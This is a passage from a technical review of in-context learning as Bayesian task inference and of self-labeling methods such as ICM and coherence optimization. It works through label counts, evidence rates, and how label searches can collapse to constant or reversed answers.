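Whether a model averages over tasks or commits to one matters more. For the electron claim, averaging gives True a probability of 0.59. A model that picked the more likely task, truth, would give True 0.95, or 0.05 if the prior were reversed. Committing to one task would make a slight inclination look like a confident judgment, and ICM's acceptance rule favors confident labels.

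*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on coin-flip sequences that repeated a pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. At first the model continued them as though they were random, but as the sequence grew it switched sharply to repeating the pattern. The researchers interpreted this as the model selecting one hypothesis instead of averaging, though averaging can also produce a sharp switch. If each example adds a steady amount to the log odds of a task, the task's posterior weight follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then rising rapidly around the point where the two hypotheses are equally likely.

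### What self-labeling needs from the theory

Self-labeling can work without exact Bayesian inference, but labels must shift weight between tasks roughly as evidence would, and the order of the examples must matter little.

The best support for the first requirement comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters up to 128 examples of how a certain persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, would answer yes-or-no questions. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in character. Their formula starts from the log odds of the persona before any examples and adds a term for the evidence:

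log odds after N examples = log prior odds + evidence, where evidence ∝ N^(1−α)

If α were zero, every example would count equally, as independent observations do under Bayes' rule. The researchers found that evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. With α at 0.5, four times as many examples would supply only twice the evidence. The full formula also covers activation steering, which changes the model's internal state directly. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, the correlation between its predictions and the model's actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas.

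This is good evidence that labels accumulate in the log odds, with each new label adding less than the one before. The main experiments are a limited guide to ICM because they used an instruction-tuned model and built up evidence for one persona at a time, whereas a self-labeling search has to handle sets in which some labels are wrong. The flipped-label experiments included mixed labels, and the larger models responded to them in the right direction. For small models, the support is weaker and depends on the task.

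The evidence on order is less reassuring. Shuffling independent examples would not change an exact Bayesian's predictions, but in Xie and colleagues' GINC experiments, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Chlon and colleagues found much smaller effects when they tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Across 16 orders of the same eight examples, the probability of the correct answer typically varied by about 1.6 percentage points. Of the 359 questions that the model got wrong after averaging over the orders, it got 319 wrong in every order. The MMLU results may understate the problem for self-labeling, because MMLU answers depend mostly on what the model already knows and little on which rule the examples follow.

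Chlon and colleagues trace the effect to positional encoding, the part of a Transformer that represents each token's position. They trained small Transformers without it, and these gave the same predictions in any order, to within rounding error. Developers cannot remove positional encoding from a finished model, but they can average the model's predictions over several orders. On multiple-choice versions of school math problems, averaging over eight orders reduced the average log loss from 1.54 to 1.49 and left accuracy near 43 percent. Doing the same in ICM would make each score depend less on one arbitrary order, but using eight orders would require about eight times as many runs of the model.

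## How many labels does it take to single out the intended task?

The number of labels a model needs depends mostly on how often the intended task and its rivals give different answers, and less on how strongly the model initially favors a rival. Both effects follow from Bayes' rule if the model applies it exactly and every label comes from the intended task, for example because experts wrote them all. A self-labeling method has no such experts, but the case with genuine labels is simpler to work out.

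### The evidence rate

Take truth as the intended task and popular belief as the spurious one. Write Bayes' rule for each task and divide one by the other. If the labels are independent once the task is fixed, and both tasks apply to the same inputs, each label multiplies the odds on truth by a ratio: its probability under truth divided by its probability under popular belief. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

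log odds after n labels = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, truth) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, popular belief)]

When the physicist labeled the electron claim True, the odds on truth rose 19-fold, which added ln 19, or 2.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the log odds. The other three labels each added ln 1, which is zero.

The evidence rate is the average amount that a label adds. Suppose the tasks disagree on a share *d* of the inputs, and each label is wrong with probability *e*, the noise. Where the tasks disagree, a correct label adds ln((1 − e)/e) and a wrong label subtracts the same amount. On average, then,

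evidence rate = d × (1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e)/e)

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two tasks, a standard measure of how quickly data reveal which of two distributions produced them.

In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give an example of how the choice of inputs affects the rate. The pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris fit both "country to capital" and "country to largest city", but Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul would immediately rule out "country to capital".

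### A worked example

Suppose truth and popular belief disagree on 5 percent of the inputs, 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and the prior favors popular belief by 100 to 1. The evidence rate is 0.05 × 0.8 × ln 9, or 0.088 nats per label. The log odds start at −ln 100, or −4.6, so the model needs about 53 labels to reach even odds. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 in favor of truth takes another 4.6 nats, for a total of about 105 labels.

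| Share of inputs on which the tasks disagree | Label noise | Evidence rate (nats per label) | Labels to even odds | Labels to 99 to 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 10% | 0.088 | 53 | 105 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.042 | 111 | 222 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.018 | 262 | 524 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.352 | 14 | 27 |
| 100% | 10% | 1.758 | 3 | 6 |

About 6 labels are enough in the last row, which uses only inputs on which the tasks disagree. The prior has a weaker effect because the number of labels depends on its logarithm. Making the prior against truth a hundred times worse, at 10,000 to 1, would add only about 52 labels to each count in the first row.

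The shift to truth is fairly abrupt. On the average path in the first row, the weight on truth is only 8 percent after 25 labels but 92 percent after 80. Until that weight reaches 50 percent, the model's most probable label for a claim like the one about electrons is the popular answer.

These counts are averages, and luck matters because so few inputs are informative, meaning that the tasks disagree on them. A set of 105 labels contains about five informative inputs. To reach 99 to 1, the correct labels on those inputs must outnumber the wrong ones by at least five, which happens only a little over 40 percent of the time with 105 labels. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes roughly 250 labels. Even if six labels all fall on informative inputs, there is a 53 percent chance that all six are correct, and a single wrong label would leave the odds at 66 to 1, below the target.

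The calculation also assumes that the model knows what fraction of the labels are wrong. If it expected 30 percent to be wrong when only 10 percent were, it would learn less from each label, and reaching odds of 99 to 1 would take about 270 labels on average. Real models may also give later labels less weight, as Bigelow and colleagues found. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of labels, and it still took 53 labels to reach even odds, reaching 99 to 1 would take about 210.

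Identification is the state in which nearly all posterior weight is on one task. With more than two tasks, it requires enough labels to rule out the task that is hardest to distinguish from truth. A task that differs from truth on half of all inputs loses its weight within a few labels, while one that differs on 1 percent may keep some weight for hundreds of labels.

### What the theorems guarantee

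Several theorems turn this arithmetic into guarantees, but they differ in whether they cover tasks as similar as truth and popular belief. The earliest for a finite number of examples comes from Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. Xie and colleagues had covered only the limit of infinitely many examples. Wies and colleagues assume that the pretraining text is a mixture of tasks and that the model has learned its next-token probabilities to within a small error. They also need three conditions on the mixture:

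- Every task has at least some minimum prior weight.
- Every token has a probability above a constant c₂ under every task, whatever text comes before it.
- Passages on either side of a line break are nearly independent. A constant c₁ measures how nearly, with 1 meaning fully independent.

If the KL divergence between the intended task and every other task is also large enough, the prompt's probability under the other tasks shrinks exponentially relative to its probability under the intended one. The model's accuracy then approaches the best that the task allows. The number of examples needed grows at most polynomially with example length and the required precision.

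The key lemma requires more than 8 × ln(1/(c₁c₂)) nats of evidence per example. In the worked example, some labels have a probability of 10 percent, so c₂ is below 0.1 and the threshold is at least 18.4 nats, about 200 times the actual evidence rate. Choosing inputs with more informative labels would not be enough to reach the threshold. Every label has a probability above c₂, so a one-token label can contribute at most ln(1/c₂) nats, an eighth of the threshold or less. The rest has to come from the inputs themselves. The main theorem has a lower threshold, ln(1/(c₁c₂)), but a single label cannot supply that much either.

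The guarantee therefore applies to tasks that a model can recognize from their inputs, as when it distinguishes judging movie reviews from checking arithmetic. This is also why the result, surprisingly, still holds when someone flips the labels at random. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it, which fits the experiments in which random labels did little harm. But judging whether claims are true and judging whether they are popularly believed can involve the same inputs, so this theorem cannot show that a model will tell the two tasks apart.

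A theorem by Wakayama and Suzuki is closer to what the example needs, because it allows any positive evidence rate. It concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor of numerical outputs, and it requires each new example to count against every wrong task type on average, whatever came before. It also limits how strongly a misleading example can point the wrong way. The extra squared error from not knowing the task type is then at most a constant times

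(prior odds against the true type) × exp(−Dk/2) + (number of wrong types) × exp(−Ck)

where *k* is the number of examples, *D* is the evidence rate against the closest rival, and *C* depends on both *D* and how much the evidence varies. The prior is only a multiplier, whereas the examples appear in the exponent.

With the numbers from the worked example, the first term falls to 0.01 after about 210 labels, twice the average number needed to reach odds of 99 to 1. The second term, which allows for unlucky runs, takes more than 1,100 labels to fall that far, because *C* is at most about 0.004 here. The theorem gets the shape of the decline right, but its label counts are much higher than those from the direct calculation. In Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments, a small GPT-2-style model trained on linear and nonlinear functions needed only a few examples to come close to a predictor given the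 function's family in advance, though more noise slowed it down.

The prior's role is clearest in a theorem by Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*. They again assume an ideal Bayesian predictor, but they allow examples that depend on one another. Their bound on the average distance between the true task and the tasks the posterior still favors is proportional to

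log(1 / prior weight of the true task) / number of examples

plus a smaller term. If the prior weight is zero, the error need not vanish however many examples the prompt contains.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks for two similar tasks, because it measures distance by how much the data they generate differs. In the worked example, a model with all its weight on popular belief would be only 0.04 nats per label from the truth, by one version of the measure. A bound that allows a small distance therefore allows the wrong task if it generates nearly the same data as the right one.

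Azizian and Hasan use the bound to compare priors of different shapes. Under a bell-curve prior, the error for an unusual task grows with the square of its distance from the typical ones. Under a heavier-tailed prior, which gives unusual tasks more weight, the error grows only with the logarithm of that distance. They trained Transformers on linear regression with both kinds of prior, and those trained with the heavier-tailed prior did better on tasks far from the center. The advantage disappeared when pretraining included few tasks, because heavy-tailed priors make it harder to generalize from a small sample. These results don't show which of two ordinary tasks a language model's prior favors.

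The range of tasks seen in pretraining can matter as much as their weights, because a model with fewer plausible tasks to choose from can identify the right one with less evidence. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained one Transformer on a 21-dimensional family of quadratic functions and another on a two-dimensional subset of it. On new functions from the subset, the second model had a squared error of 0.08 after four examples, compared with 0.67 for the first. Ridge regression, which fitted all 21 coefficients separately for each prompt, needed 16 to 20 examples to match the second model.

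Tong and colleagues bound the error of an actual model and split that error much as Wakayama and Suzuki do. The part that comes from uncertainty about the task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate set by the closest rival task.

Tong and colleagues also treat the written instruction as evidence. An instruction that covers the whole prompt shifts the log odds once, so the labels can eventually outweigh it. A different misleading instruction beside every example adds a new shift each time, so the labels may never outweigh them all. To test this, they gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model up to 50 addition problems written with the wrong symbol. When the symbol was always a multiplication sign, the model's probabilities for the correct digits settled as examples accumulated. When the wrong symbol varied from problem to problem, the probabilities kept fluctuating. By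 the same reasoning, the single task description in a self-labeling prompt acts like part of the prior.

### When the labels settle an answer but not the task

Labels can determine the right answer to a question without determining which task is intended. This distinction is clearest when the labels contain no noise, because a single conflicting label then rules a task out. The tasks that fit every label make up the version space. If they all give the same answer to a question, the labels determine that answer, even if several tasks remain. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) works this out exactly for a simple family of linear tasks.

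A small case has three switches. The hidden task is a choice of which switches matter, and the label is "odd" or "even" according to how many of those switches are on. Suppose the prompt contains two examples:

- Switches 1 and 2 are on, and the label is odd.
- Switches 2 and 3 are on, and the label is odd.

Two tasks fit the labels. In one, only switch 2 matters, and in the other, only switches 1 and 3 matter. Both tasks give "even" when only switches 1 and 3 are on, so the labels determine the answer for that input. They don't determine it when only switch 1 is on, because the two tasks then give different answers.

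In general, a set of labels settles an answer exactly when every two remaining tasks that disagree on the answer also disagree on at least one labeled input. Alpay and Alakkad prove that finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist. They also calculate that, with ten switches, ten random examples identify the whole task 29 percent of the time and settle any particular question 61 percent of the time. Three more examples raise the chance of identifying the whole task to 88 percent. The proofs are short, sound linear algebra, but real labels are noisy and few language tasks are linear.

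In the worked example, truth and popular belief give the same answer on 95 percent of inputs, so the model's answers there don't depend on which of the two tasks it infers from the labels. A model that always followed popular belief would still be right 95 percent of the time. High accuracy on a test of ordinary claims is therefore weak evidence that the labels have identified the intended task. Accuracy on the inputs where the two tasks disagree is the informative measure.

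### Ambiguous and identifying examples

Tong and colleagues tested whether the choice of examples matters as much in real models as the theory predicts. In one task, Qwen3 models had to name the sport associated with a country. The "identifying" examples used distinctive national sports, while the "ambiguous" ones used sports that might belong to the country for several reasons. The 235-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent with eight identifying examples and 20 percent with eight ambiguous ones. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 56 and 16 percent. Going from two to eight examples helped the larger model only when the examples were identifying; with ambiguous ones, its accuracy fell from 27 to 20 percent.

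Results on a similar task, naming a person associated with a company, fit the theory less well. Identifying examples again did better at every length, but the larger model's accuracy fell from 94 percent with two of them to 85 percent with eight. More evidence about the task should not lower accuracy. The researchers drew their examples from pools of only ten pairs each, and the two pools may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they resembled the test questions.

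A controlled experiment avoids these problems because its evidence rate can be calculated exactly. The model is given pairs of numbers, each with an answer, and must infer whether the hidden task is addition, subtraction or multiplication. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so each answer is the remainder after division by 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three tasks, so it provides no evidence. Another 242 pairs give three different answers, and each provides 5.41 nats on average when 5 percent of the answers are wrong. That is about three times as much as the most informative labels in the worked example, because the noise is lower and a wrong answer can be any of 16 numbers, which makes a rival task unlikely to produce the right answer by chance.

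Tong and colleagues varied the share of identifying pairs and compared exact Bayesian inference with small Transformers they had trained on the three tasks. The table gives the average error in inferring the task.

| Share of identifying pairs | Predictor | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | Exact Bayesian | 50% | 22% | 1.2% | under 0.01% |
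| 25% | Trained Transformer | 66% | 56% | 29% | 4.8% |
| 100% | Exact Bayesian | 4.1% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 100% | Trained Transformer | 50% | 18% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

The Transformers responded to the evidence rate in the predicted direction, but they needed many more examples than the Bayesian. Even when every pair was identifying, their error after 4 examples was larger than the Bayesian's after one. The uninformative pairs may also have increased their error. With 64 examples, of which about 16 were identifying, their error was more than three times as high as with 16 identifying pairs alone. Chance variation in the number of identifying pairs explains some of this difference, and the training data may explain more, since it rarely repeated the pair (0, 0). Counts like 53 and 105 are better read as lower limits for real models than as forecasts.

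### Good predictions without the right rule

Even when labels fit only one rule, a language model may not recover it. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) built 48 artificial concepts from attributes that could be low, medium or high. A concept might require certain levels for all of several attributes, for any one of them, or for some minimum number of them. Each prompt had 100 or 200 labeled examples, and they confirmed, partly by checking every alternative, that the examples left only one concept in the version space. Ambiguous evidence therefore could not explain a model's failure to find the concept.

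Four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters predicted new labels with 67 to 83 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent. When asked to state the rule, no model ever named exactly the right set of attributes. The models typically listed about seven of the seven or eight available attributes, although each concept used at most four. The best model described a rule equivalent to the right one in 6 percent of cases for one type of concept, and almost every other score was zero. Applying the stated rules to the test questions gave only 50 to 63 percent accuracy and reversed about a third of the models' correct predictions.

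A model may have learned the rule even if it cannot state it, because putting a rule into words is a separate skill. But the models' wrong predictions show that they were not using all the evidence in the prompt, since a learner that had identified the concept would have labeled every test question correctly. After Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, both to state rules and to predict labels, its prediction accuracy on new concepts rose from 64 to 98 percent, and it stated an equivalent rule 97 percent of the time. Training on rules alone taught it to state them almost as well but reduced its prediction accuracy to chance.

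Asking a model which rule it has inferred is therefore an unreliable check on self-labeling. The model may describe its rule as "is the claim true?" but label by popular belief, or give a muddled description and still label well.

### Correct examples that mislead

The log-odds calculation assumes that every correct label on an informative input raises the odds of the intended task. But Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found that correct examples can lower accuracy. They gave models 32 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, then edited some to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. For example, they changed "I can say ... that this film is wonderful", labeled positive, to "I can't say ... that this film is wonderful", labeled negative.

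With all 32 examples edited, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 96.4 to 56.9 percent accuracy on ordinary sentences, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 98.2 to 66.0 percent. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed. Replacing the examples with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", lowered accuracy much less, so the models had not simply lost track of the task. Llama 2's accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. When the researchers edited 28 of them, it was 58 percent if the four unedited examples came first and 73 percent if the edited ones were in random positions.

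Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model infers more than the task from its examples, including what kind of inputs to expect and which features to rely on. The result may also occur because two tasks agree on the examples. If most of the edited sentences negate a positive or negative word, "give the opposite of the word's usual sentiment" fits them about as well as "judge the sentiment". The two rules give different answers on ordinary sentences, but the prompt no longer contains any.

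The same thing could happen to a prompt made only of claims on which truth and popular belief disagree. Six such labels are enough to reject popular belief in the worked example, but they fit a contrarian rule, "give the opposite of what most people believe", just as well as they fit truth. Only claims on which most people are right provide evidence against the contrarian rule. If half the inputs are of each kind, each label provides an average of 0.88 nats of evidence against each of the two wrong rules, and it takes about 11 labels to move the odds between truth and popular belief from 100 to 1 against truth to 99 to 1 in its favor.

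## Which labels score highest when the model writes them itself?

When a model writes its own labels, the highest score in a large set goes to the task it can predict most confidently, whether or not people intended that task. The guarantees for genuine labels do not prevent this. Xie and colleagues proved that a model settles on the concept shared by the examples in its prompt. That concept is truth if experts labeled the claims, but if a search has labeled every claim True, the theorem predicts that the model will settle on "always answer True".

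### The prior counts once, confidence counts every time

The toy model below is derived from the Bayesian account but does not come from a published paper. Suppose a model follows Bayes' rule exactly, the labels are independent once the task is fixed, and the inputs reveal nothing about the task. The model's confidence under task *t*, cₜ(xᵢ), is the probability it gives to the most probable label for input xᵢ. The best labeling under *t* gives every input its most probable label.

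One way to score a labeling is by its coherence, the joint log probability of all the labels. In the toy model, the joint probability is an average over tasks:

P(labels) = Σ p(task) × P(y₁ | x₁, task) × P(y₂ | x₂, task) × …

For the best labeling under *t*, task *t* contributes its prior times the product of its confidences. The other tasks can only add to that, so

coherence of the best labeling under t ≥ log p(t) + Σᵢ log cₜ(xᵢ)

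The two sides differ by −log p(t | labels), which is close to zero once the labels identify *t*. No labeling's score can exceed the largest of these sums, taken over all tasks, by more than the logarithm of the number of tasks.

The sum includes the prior once but adds a confidence term for every label. In a large enough set, a task with even slightly higher average confidence will therefore outscore one with a higher prior. This hurts if the more predictable task is an unintended one. If the intended task is the most predictable, its labels will score highest even when its prior is low and no correct labels are supplied.

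*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives an example with only two answers. A model must say which sauce someone puts on burgers and which on fries. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard is the better guess for burgers alone (0.35 against 0.3), but the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both. If "mayonnaise on everything" and "no mayonnaise" are treated as tasks, the first has the lower prior (0.3 against 0.7). It still yields the most coherent pair because it determines both answers, whereas "no mayonnaise" leaves two equally likely sauces for each food.

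The same thing can happen with truth and popular belief. Suppose the prior favors truth by 100 to 1, but the model is 95 percent confident about what most people believe and only 90 percent confident about what is true. Each label gives popular belief an advantage of ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054 nats, so its labeling has the higher coherence beyond about 85 labels. The share of inputs on which the tasks disagree hardly matters here, provided it is large enough to distinguish the tasks by their labels. With genuine labels, that share largely determined how fast truth won.

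ICM maximizes mutual predictability instead. As *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* points out, it differs from coherence only in conditioning each label on all the others, not just on the ones before it. In the toy model, each of its terms is

log Σ p(task | all other labels) × P(yᵢ | xᵢ, task)

Once the other labels identify task *t*, this is just log cₜ(xᵢ), which doesn't depend on the prior. The prior still affects how many labels it takes to identify a task, but after that it no longer lowers the score of an implausible task.

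### A constant answer can beat the truth

The most predictable task is to give every input the same answer. Suppose labeling claims by truth has a prior of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.8, because the model is only fairly sure which claims are true. "Always answer True" has a prior of 0.000001 and a confidence of 0.999. Suppose also that the data are balanced, meaning that the model would label half the claims True and half False if it judged them by truth.

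If the labels really came from truth, the constant task would have no chance. Each label would add an average of 2.95 nats to the log odds of truth, which already start at 100,000 to 1. But when the model writes the labels, the best labeling under each task competes on its own terms:

- Truth: ln 0.1 + n ln 0.8 = −2.30 − 0.223n
- Always True: ln 0.000001 + n ln 0.999 = −13.82 − 0.001n

The constant task starts 11.5 nats behind and gains 0.222 nats with every label, so its coherence is higher beyond about 52 labels. Its mutual predictability becomes higher with far fewer labels. The table gives both scores, calculated exactly but considering only these two tasks.

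| Number of labels | Coherence, truth | Coherence, all True | Mutual predictability, truth | Mutual predictability, all True |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | −4.5 | −11.4 | −2.2 | −8.7 |
| 16 | −5.9 | −13.8 | −3.6 | −1.3 |
| 60 | −15.7 | −13.9 | −13.4 | −0.1 |
| 200 | −46.9 | −14.0 | −44.6 | −0.2 |

The early switch happens because a short run of constant labels can change the model's predictions. On balanced data, each True label multiplies the odds of the constant task by about 2.5 on average. The weight on that task is 9 percent after 10 such labels, about 60 percent after 13 and 96 percent after 16. From about the 13th label on, the model gives True the highest probability for any claim, true or false.

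With roughly 13 to 52 labels, a set of constant labels can sustain itself even though labeling by truth has higher coherence. A model given a set labeled all True will keep adding True labels. Changing one label at a time won't correct the set, because each change makes that label less predictable from the rest.

The problem comes from searching for the single most probable labeling. Truth has a prior 100,000 times as large as the constant task's, but its probability is spread over a huge number of labelings, because many combinations of answers are plausible when the model is 80 percent sure of each claim. The constant task puts nearly all of its probability on one labeling. If a developer sampled whole labelings from the model's joint distribution, a constant-task labeling would appear once in a million draws, regardless of the set size.

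*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* proposes a method between sampling and maximizing. It raises each labeling's probability to a power β before sampling, so that β = 1 is ordinary sampling and a very large β amounts to maximizing. In the toy model, ordinary sampling never favors the constant task, but sampling with β = 2 does once there are more than about 60 labels. A moderate β therefore gives little protection against the constant task in large sets.

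### Ruling out constant labels

Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) found in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* that maximizing joint probability directly can lead to the same answer for every input. They fine-tuned a copy of a model to answer each input separately and rewarded it when the original model gave its answers a high joint probability. Their explanation, which matches the toy model, is that the original model gives an answer a high probability when every input in its context has that answer.

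Their remedy is a bonus for using the answers equally often. It is ten times the entropy of the average answer distribution, so with two possible answers it ranges from 0 for constant labels to 6.9 for an even split. The rest of their score is an average log probability per label. The constant task in the example leads by at most 0.22 on that part, so the bonus easily outweighs that lead.

The bonus works less well when the correct labels are lopsided. Suppose 99 percent of the scripts in a set are safe. The correct labels then get a bonus of only 0.6, while an even split gets 6.9. To produce an even split, the model would have to mislabel 49 percent of the scripts. Even if it were 99 percent sure of every correct label, this would lower the average log probability by at most 2.3, so the wrong labels would score higher. The bootstrapping method of Shrivastava and colleagues similarly assumes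 that the labels are roughly balanced, because it fills each prompt with equal numbers of True and False labels.

Canavan and colleagues expect data to be lopsided in many safety applications, such as detecting malicious code, where most available examples are harmless. They tested several methods on command sequences of which 99 or 100 percent were safe. No unsupervised method had more than a 75 percent chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Lopsided data was not the only difficulty, since one of the better methods reached only about 75 percent with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model even on balanced data.

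ICM relies on logical consistency instead. On Alpaca, exactly one of the two opposite claims about each pair of responses must be True, so every consistent labeling is half True and half False. "Always answer True" then gets half of the labels wrong, and its average log probability per label falls from −0.001 to −3.45. Truth stays at −0.22 and scores higher at any set size.

ICM's repair step prevents it from labeling everything True. The penalty in its score is too small to do this, because at α = 50, labeling everything True would lose about 1 point per label, even counting the penalty for contradictions, while labeling by truth would lose 11.

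The constraints do not rule out the same labelings in every dataset. The table applies the rules as Shrivastava and colleagues describe them.

| Dataset | Rule | All True | All False | Every correct label reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | One of two opposite claims is True, the other False | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| GSM8K verification | Two different final answers cannot both be True | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded if a problem has two different wrong answers |
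| TruthfulQA | Answers in opposite golden groups get opposite labels | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |

The TruthfulQA row assumes that each question has both correct and incorrect answers. For the math problems, the rule allows a model to label every solution False. An all-False labeling should be as predictable as an all-True one, yet ICM's labels for this task produced 77 percent accuracy. Something besides the rule must have kept the search from settling on all-False labels.

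Wen and colleagues ran ICM without its logical consistency constraint. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where the results were only moderately worse. Across tasks, removing the constraint often left the best runs as accurate as before but made collapse more likely. They conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to ICM's success and that consistency mainly prevents bad runs. That seems fair for TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca, mutual predictability alone usually produced useless labels.

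The toy model predicts the direction of this difference. Constant labels would become more coherent than the intended ones after about 30 labels on Alpaca and about 120 on TruthfulQA. These estimates assume the example's priors and that the model's confidence was similar to the accuracy that ICM's labels led to (68 percent on Alpaca and 91 percent on TruthfulQA). But the toy model also predicts that constant labels eventually score higher on both datasets, so it doesn't explain why collapse was rare on TruthfulQA.

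### A labeling and its reverse

Anyone who looks at the set will notice if every label is the same. It's harder to notice if every label is reversed, because reversed labels divide the claims into the same two groups as correct ones.

Suppose the labels are X and Y, which have no established meaning. The rule "X if the claim is true, Y if it is false" is as plausible as its reverse before the model has seen any labels, and the model is equally confident under both. The two labelings therefore have the same coherence and mutual predictability, however many claims the set contains. Maximizing the score can separate true claims from false ones but cannot determine which group is true.

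The words True and False break this tie, because text that calls true claims False is rare. In the toy model, they do so only through the prior. Suppose the reversed task has a prior 10,000 times lower than that of truth, and both have a confidence of 0.8. Reversed labels then score 9.2 nats (ln 10,000) lower on coherence, whether the set contains 20 labels or 2,000.

Under mutual predictability, even that fixed advantage disappears as the number of labels grows. With 8 labels, the correct set still leads the reversed set by 2.7 nats. With 20, the lead is practically zero, because any 19 reversed labels are enough to identify the reversed task. The search would then have to rely on its early labels, chosen while the prior still matters, to start in the right direction.

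Reversed labels may be less of a problem in real models. In the flipped-label experiments, many small models fell to chance accuracy instead of applying the reversed rule. Such a model is less confident when labels are reversed than when they are correct, so the correct labeling gains a small scoring advantage with each label. This advantage would disappear in larger models that follow flipped labels well, even though the same ability makes them better at using labels as evidence.

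Methods that use no label words have no prior for choosing between a labeling and its reverse. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Wen and colleagues compared with ICM, trains a probe on a model's internal activations to find a direction along which a claim and its negation receive confident, opposite scores. The reversed direction meets this requirement equally well, so the training objective cannot determine which end means true.

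Researchers use golden labels to choose the direction. Wen and colleagues reported whichever direction was more accurate, and Canavan and colleagues chose the one that ranked correct answers higher. This choice supplies only one bit of information, but without it a probe that would be 90 percent accurate in one direction could just as easily be read in the other and be 10 percent accurate. Even with golden labels setting the direction and the best layer of the model chosen afterwards, CCS scored 67 percent on the math task, 63 percent on TruthfulQA and 53 percent on Alpaca, well below ICM on all three.

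### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model identifies the highest-scoring labeling, but an approximate search like ICM's may never reach it. In the toy model, such a search would usually avoid constant labels. ICM starts with eight random labels, about half of them False, and each False label cuts the odds of "always answer True" by a factor of 200 to 800. The model would then label the next claims by truth, which would add more False labels and make the constant task even less plausible.

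That makes the frequent collapse on Alpaca harder to explain. A plausible cause is a less rigid rule, such as "True is the more common label", which a few False labels do not contradict. Almost three quarters of random starts with eight labels are uneven. If the model can barely tell which response is better, it may predict the more common label, and ICM always assigns the label the model predicts. Each new label then makes the majority larger. This would also explain why TruthfulQA is less prone to collapse, as the model's predictions are more confident for many of those answers. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

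Replacing the best guess with a random draw does not necessarily stop the drift. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly redrew its answers to school math problems, using its other answers as examples. When it drew only from predictions based on the latest answers, the runs varied widely and some collapsed onto a narrow set of responses. The researchers reduced this by drawing half of the answers from predictions based on the original prompt. In terms of the toy model, this change counts the prior at every answer instead of once.

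Real models are also sensitive to the order of examples, so a labeling could score highest just because its examples are in a favorable order. Gadetsky and colleagues address this by averaging their score over randomly drawn sequences of inputs. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* argues that well-mixed examples should keep the effect small, but acknowledges that nobody has bounded the error for in-context learning.

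The toy model also assumes that the inputs reveal nothing about the task, which is rarely true. For the TruthfulQA question about European cities, a document that marked London, Rome and Moscow all True would be strange because those answers contradict each other. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that this contradiction may make the model less confident in all-True labels before any explicit rule rejects them.

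Unlike the prior, evidence from the inputs can grow with the size of the set. In the example, each constant label multiplies the odds of the constant task by about 2.5. If each input were, on average, at least 2.5 times as likely to appear in a document that separates true claims from false ones as in a document that marks everything True, the inputs would cancel the effect of the labels, and constant labels would never take over. The inputs give little protection against labels that follow popular belief, because a list of common misconceptions is just as natural in a document about what people believe as in one about what is true.

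## Is there a guarantee that the most coherent labels are correct?

No theorem guarantees that the most coherent labels are correct if a method never checks any label against a correct answer. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* comes closest. It proves that coherence helps find correct labels when some are already available, but only conjectures that maximizing coherence alone can also help find them.

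### Coherence as description length

The paper writes coherence as a sum in which the model predicts each label from the ones before it:

coherence = Σₙ log₂ P(yₙ | xₙ, labeled examples 1 to n − 1)

For an exact Bayesian, these probabilities multiply to give the joint probability of the whole set, so the order of the labels doesn't matter. In mutual predictability, the model also sees the later labels. The product is then not a joint probability, because any two labels are each used as evidence for the other.

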